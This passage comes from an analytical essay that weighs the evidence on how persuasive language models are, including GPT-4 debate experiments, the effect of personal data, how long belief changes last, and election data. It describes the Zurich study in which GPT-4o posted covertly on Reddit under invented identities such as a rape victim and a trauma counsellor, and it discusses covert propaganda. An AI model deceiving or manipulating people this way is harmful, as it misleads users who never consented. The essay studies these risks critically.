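Chance alone could explain the difference. If personal data really added only half a point out of 100, an experiment the size of Salvi's would almost never detect it. When a small experiment finds a clear gain, the estimate is likely to be too high, because only an overestimate would be large enough to be distinguishable from chance.

The studies also used different baselines. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, even the most basic prompt told the model to be as persuasive as it could, so personal information had to add to the effect of that instruction. In Salvi's study, GPT-4 without personal data had no such instruction. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a paper on adapting a chatbot's persuasion to physiological signals, likewise describes large studies as finding little added value over "strong generic prompts".

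Personal data may have been more useful in Salvi's debates than elsewhere. His participants argued for randomly assigned sides, so their messages gave GPT-4 little information about what they really believed, and their political affiliation could provide some of it. In an ordinary conversation, people reveal their views and concerns as they talk, and any capable model can respond to them. Timm and colleagues gave every version of their debater the participant's initial rating and written opinion, so even the version without personal details already had what was probably the most useful information.

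GPT-4 also had only one or two sentences per stage. Personal information could matter more under that limit, because a debater has to choose the best argument instead of using 20. This would help explain the small gain in the longer conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied, but it fits poorly with the donation study, where posts were limited to 280 characters and tailoring GPT-4.5's posts did not improve their persuasiveness ratings.

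The kind of data may matter too. The experiments by Matz and Simchon used psychological profiles or personality traits and found gains, while those by Hackenburg and Margetts used demographic and political details and found none. If that pattern holds, Salvi's six survey answers should have helped little. But the pattern rests on few experiments, and the personality test in *Tailored Truths* brought no visible benefit.

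Tailoring works only if people respond differently to the same argument. If the same argument for a basic income works best on nearly everyone, knowing the reader's age or party gives GPT-4 little reason to choose another. Hackenburg and colleagues interpret the small gain they found from tailoring as evidence that people's responses to political messages differ only slightly.

Chance and the unequal prompts are the most convincing explanations, because they don't require anything unusual about the debates. A larger experiment could test the explanations by giving both versions of GPT-4 the same instruction to persuade and letting half the participants argue for the side they agree with.

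### Where would a chatbot get the data?

The study gave GPT-4 accurate survey answers, so the model did not have to collect personal information. In Science Media Centre Spain's collection of reactions, David Losada questioned whether an AI could obtain details such as ethnicity or political affiliation in a real setting. Josep Curto, who directs a master's programme in business intelligence at the Open University of Catalonia, wanted a test in which the model itself gathers information about the user, which he considers the usual situation.

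Chatbots can get personal information in several ways. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes how assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude let users share their occupation, interests or values, and store memories about them to use in later answers. *Tailored to you* (2026) lists data from other companies' apps as another possible source. Salvi and colleagues cite research in which language models and other AI systems inferred personal attributes from people's social media posts and Facebook likes.

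Inferences can be wrong, however, and the donation experiments suggest that a wrong profile can hurt persuasion more than a right one helps. Caffier and colleagues used an extreme mismatch, in which an older, religious, conservative man might see a post written for a young, secular, liberal woman. A chatbot that misjudged only one of these traits would probably lose less of its persuasiveness. Participants in the GPT-4 debates had described themselves only minutes earlier, so the experiment measured the effect of accurate personal data.

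## Do the changes last, and would they happen outside the experiment?

The main result of the GPT-4 study is based on participants' own ratings of the proposition just after the debate. A rating closer to GPT-4's side could mean that GPT-4 changed someone's mind, but people can also change their rating for other reasons.

### What a rating can miss

One such reason is a demand effect. Anyone who sees the opening question again after a debate can guess that the study is about changing minds. Some people will change their rating to please the researchers, and others will repeat their first answer to look consistent.

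Random assignment addresses much of this problem. Everyone answered the same questions, so a general wish to please or to look consistent should affect every condition about equally and cancel out when the researchers compare them. Pressure that differs between conditions wouldn't cancel out. For example, most of GPT-4's opponents recognized it as an AI, and some may have guessed that the researchers hoped it would win. But participants couldn't tell whether GPT-4 had their survey answers, so this guess should have helped both versions. GPT-4's estimated lead over people was only 21.9% without personal data, so the guess would leave much of its 81.2% lead with personal data unexplained, though both estimates are imprecise.

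Participants may also have treated the question as a verdict on the debate. Salvi and colleagues raise this possibility, writing that people may find it easier to accept that they have "somewhat lost the debate" when there is no human on the other side. Someone could concede the debate without changing their opinion of school uniforms. Random assignment shows that the opponent caused the difference in ratings, but not whether the ratings reflect beliefs or a judgement about who argued better.

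The ratings from debates between people are also ambiguous. On average, they moved towards the side that participants had to defend. Participants may have persuaded themselves, or they may have stayed in role, because someone who has just spent ten minutes defending uniforms may feel awkward about rating them a 2. Asking again days later, in a survey that seemed unrelated, would help to separate these explanations.

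Even sincere ratings may not predict well what people do. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model that argued for or against it. The models substantially raised and lowered belief. Participants also wrote mock social media posts. Arguing against the theory had a large effect on these posts, but arguing for it had little, even though it had increased belief in the theory.

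Newer models have influenced choices that involve money, including the charity donations that Hackenburg and colleagues measured and the answers in the prize quiz. Those results make it less likely that AI persuasion in general only leads people to change their ratings out of politeness, but they can't show whether the ratings in the GPT-4 debates reflected real changes of opinion.

### How long might the effect last?

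Salvi and his colleagues did not survey participants again later, so it is unknown whether GPT-4's lead lasted even a day. Researchers on two other projects did follow up with their participants.

In the earlier study, from 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had GPT-4 try to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Belief fell by 20%, and the reduction still held two months later, according to Linch's 2026 article for the research organization Forethought, *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*.

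The other is Lin, Czarnek and colleagues' *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, December 2025), in which voters in the United States, Canada and Poland talked with a chatbot that supported one of the leading candidates in a national election. Vargiu and Nai's (2025) commentary on the American results, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, puts the initial shift at around 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale and reports that roughly a third of it remained a month later. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* gives the initial shift as nearly four points. On either figure, only about one point remained after a month.

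The subject may explain why one effect lasted better than the other. A conspiracy theory rests on factual claims, and someone who learns that a claim is false may have no reason to return to it. Voters in a campaign, however, keep hearing from both sides. What people hear afterwards can matter a great deal. In Costello and colleagues' 2026 experiments, later corrections reversed the increase in belief that the AI had produced.

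Neither project settles how long the effect lasted in Salvi's debates. Both measured how long an AI's influence lasts, but neither included human persuaders, so they can't show whether an AI's lead over people lasts. The lead would stay the same if people forgot a human opponent's arguments just as slowly, and would shrink if they remembered those arguments longer.

Salvi's participants were assigned sides, so they may have been persuaded by their own arguments as well as their opponent's, whereas participants in the other two projects discussed views they already held. If the effect of GPT-4's arguments faded first, participants would move back towards the side they had defended, and GPT-4's lead would disappear. If self-persuasion faded first, people in every condition would move towards their opponent's side, and the lead could last. Debaters in the tournaments showed some self-persuasion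 on the second day, but none of them faced an AI opponent.

A follow-up would also have needed many more people. If a third of personalized GPT-4's 0.36-point lead had survived for a month, as in the American voter experiment, the remaining 0.12 points would have been half the study's margin of error of 0.24 points, even if every participant had returned. A study would need roughly eight times as many participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a lead that small, and more to allow for dropout. Dropout can also bias the result if people who disliked the debate are less likely to come back.

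### Staged debates and ordinary conversation

Because their debates were timed, staged and anonymous, Salvi and colleagues call their work a "proof of concept" and leave open the question of how persuasive language models are "in the wild".

Salvi was bolder when he spoke to Dolan for PsyPost in July 2025. His main message, which PsyPost used as its headline, was that "AI's superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality". He called the 64% figure "a landslide" and described how "armies of bots" might work on undecided voters. He also said that most online conversations unfold quite differently from his debates, and that it was "still an open question" whether the AI could hold its ground in them.

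The caveat is a better description of the evidence, which covers only debates with ordinary Prolific workers under particular rules.

The artificial setting probably exaggerated the AI's power in one respect, because participants had agreed to sit through a whole debate, while people elsewhere can leave. But the setting may also have made participants harder to persuade. People are reluctant to argue with an AI, which makes them easier to persuade. In Tomaino's experiments, this reluctance weakened and the AI's advantage shrank when participants had the explicit goal of persuading their partner. Everyone in the GPT-4 debates had that goal, but someone who asks a chatbot for advice usually doesn't.

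Participants also knew that their opponent was trying to change their mind. Nature Asia (2025) cites the same awareness in the voter experiments as a reason to doubt that the results would carry over to real politics. The doubt is reasonable, but the experiments could overstate or understate the real effect, since people might resist less if they didn't know that an AI was trying to persuade them.

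### Evidence from closer to ordinary life

Researchers from the University of Zurich tested this on people who didn't know they were in an experiment. They had GPT-4o reply through anonymous accounts on Reddit's r/changemyview, where users post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. They did this without the forum's knowledge. According to Linch, the accounts changed minds at a rate that put them in the 98th percentile of real users. GPT-4o scored lower, at around the 78th percentile, when OpenAI paid contractors to rate arguments written for similar posts.

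The Zurich researchers abandoned the study in 2025 after a backlash. The users had not consented, and the AI had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The 98th-percentile figure comes from an unpublished draft, so it deserves less weight than a published result. The false identities also make it hard to interpret, because if a reader changed their mind after an invented first-hand account, we learn little about whether AI argues better than people who tell the truth.

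Linch counters that the dishonesty makes the experiment more realistic, because anyone using AI to manipulate people would probably lie too. That is a good reason to take the experiment seriously as a warning about malicious use. But r/changemyview is still a favourable setting for persuasion, since people who post there have asked to hear the other side.

Another way to get closer to real politics is to compare chatbots with campaign advertisements. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 people from Prolific. In the first, some participants watched a 30-to-60-second video in favour of letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Others discussed the issue with one of four chatbots. Compared with an unrelated video, the advocacy video raised support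 by 13.5 percentage points and the chatbots by 20.3.

This comparison is more useful for politics than a debate between strangers, but two of the objections to Salvi's study still apply. Participants gave their opinions immediately afterwards, and the researchers decided who would talk to a chatbot. The typical conversation also contained over 600 words from the chatbot, so it probably held people's attention for longer than the video. Although a campaign can show a short advertisement to people who have no interest in it, it can't make them talk to a chatbot.

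Most people who use chatbots aren't in a debate. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, looked for persuasion in chatbot replies to everyday requests for information and advice. They took questions from Reddit on marketing, politics, mental health and general knowledge, and simulated 6,000 conversations with five language models. All but three of the 7,657 AI replies contained at least one persuasive technique, compared with 63.4% of human comments on the same questions.

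Those figures are less alarming than they sound, because the list of techniques includes logical reasoning and encouragement, which most helpful answers contain. Language models also wrote the users' side of the conversations, so there were no real beliefs to change. The audit is more relevant to Salvi's study for its finding that the models used more selective framing when the researchers told them to persuade, and that the share of replies encouraging users to reflect fell from about 21% to 4%. GPT-4's performance when told to persuade may therefore be a poor guide to how an ordinary assistant affects its users.

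### Why isn't the influence easier to see?

If AI persuades so well in experiments, its effects should eventually appear elsewhere, but three writers argued in the autumn of 2026 that they hadn't. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026), who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and says getting someone's attention is harder. Simon also cites an estimate that, including the cost of reaching people, AI persuasion costs US$48 to US$75 per persuaded voter, against US$100 for traditional campaigning. The saving is real but modest for a technology that can talk to thousands of people at once.

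Linch's best guess is that current AI is more persuasive than an average person but less persuasive than an average professional. This is lower than the experiments suggest, partly because Linch defines persuasion broadly, including building relationships and capturing attention. Linch also gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to experiments described in the article as "quite contrived".

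Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, makes the most detailed case. In the 2026 American midterm elections, campaigns spent at least US$187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans did about 90% of that spending and lost heavily, and polls had underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. In one campaign, a chatbot texted voters, and only 1.7% replied. Of those, 10% to 20% stayed engaged for an hour or more, or about two or three of every thousand people contacted. Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in *Science*, gives a similar figure, with only 73 of 8,000 people willing to talk to an AI about politics.

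The response rates are the strongest part of this argument because they measure the step that experiments skip. Tadepalli also suggests that people who volunteer for experiments don't hold their beliefs very strongly, but the voter experiments offer some evidence against that. PsyPost reports that opinions shifted even among strong partisans, and Vargiu and Nai note that the chatbots were better at winning over a candidate's opponents than at mobilizing supporters.

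The election results are much weaker evidence. The US$187 million paid for advertisements made with AI, so the results are hardly a test of what a chatbot can do in conversation. Nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without the advertisements, and polls can miss by four points for many reasons.

Chatbots could persuade some voters without causing a visible swing. In Lin and colleagues' American experiment, talking with a pro-Harris chatbot raised the share of people who said they would vote for Kamala Harris by about 2 percentage points. If a campaign texted a million voters and 1.7% replied, 17,000 people would talk to its chatbot. Even if every reply led to a full conversation and every stated intention became a vote, a 2-point effect would add only about 340 votes, too few for any poll to detect. The lack of a visible swing fits Simon's view that the main obstacle is getting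 people's attention, but it doesn't show that chatbots fail to persuade those who listen.

Salvi acknowledged to Dolan that there was no evidence that AI played a significant role in the 2024 elections, but said that such influence is hard to trace. That is true, but the difficulty of tracing influence isn't evidence that it exists. A campaign could measure its chatbot's influence by choosing at random which voters the chatbot contacts, then surveying everyone on the original list, including those who never replied to it.

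The influence of covert propaganda is also hard to judge, because undetected operations are missing from the evidence. Tadepalli points out that none of the five foreign operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject gained much of an audience, but OpenAI had caught all five, and they used models from 2024 or earlier. Tadepalli also asks whether anyone has seen an obvious bot change someone's mind. But people remember only the bots they recognize, and the accounts in the Reddit experiment were covert.

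Getting people's attention is less of an obstacle when they start the conversation themselves. Someone who asks an assistant which candidate has the better housing policy has already decided to listen. Chen and colleagues warn that a malicious actor who gained control of such a system could exploit people's reliance on it. Tadepalli's evidence comes from campaigns and social media, where persuaders have to seek out their audience, so it has little bearing on conversations that users start.
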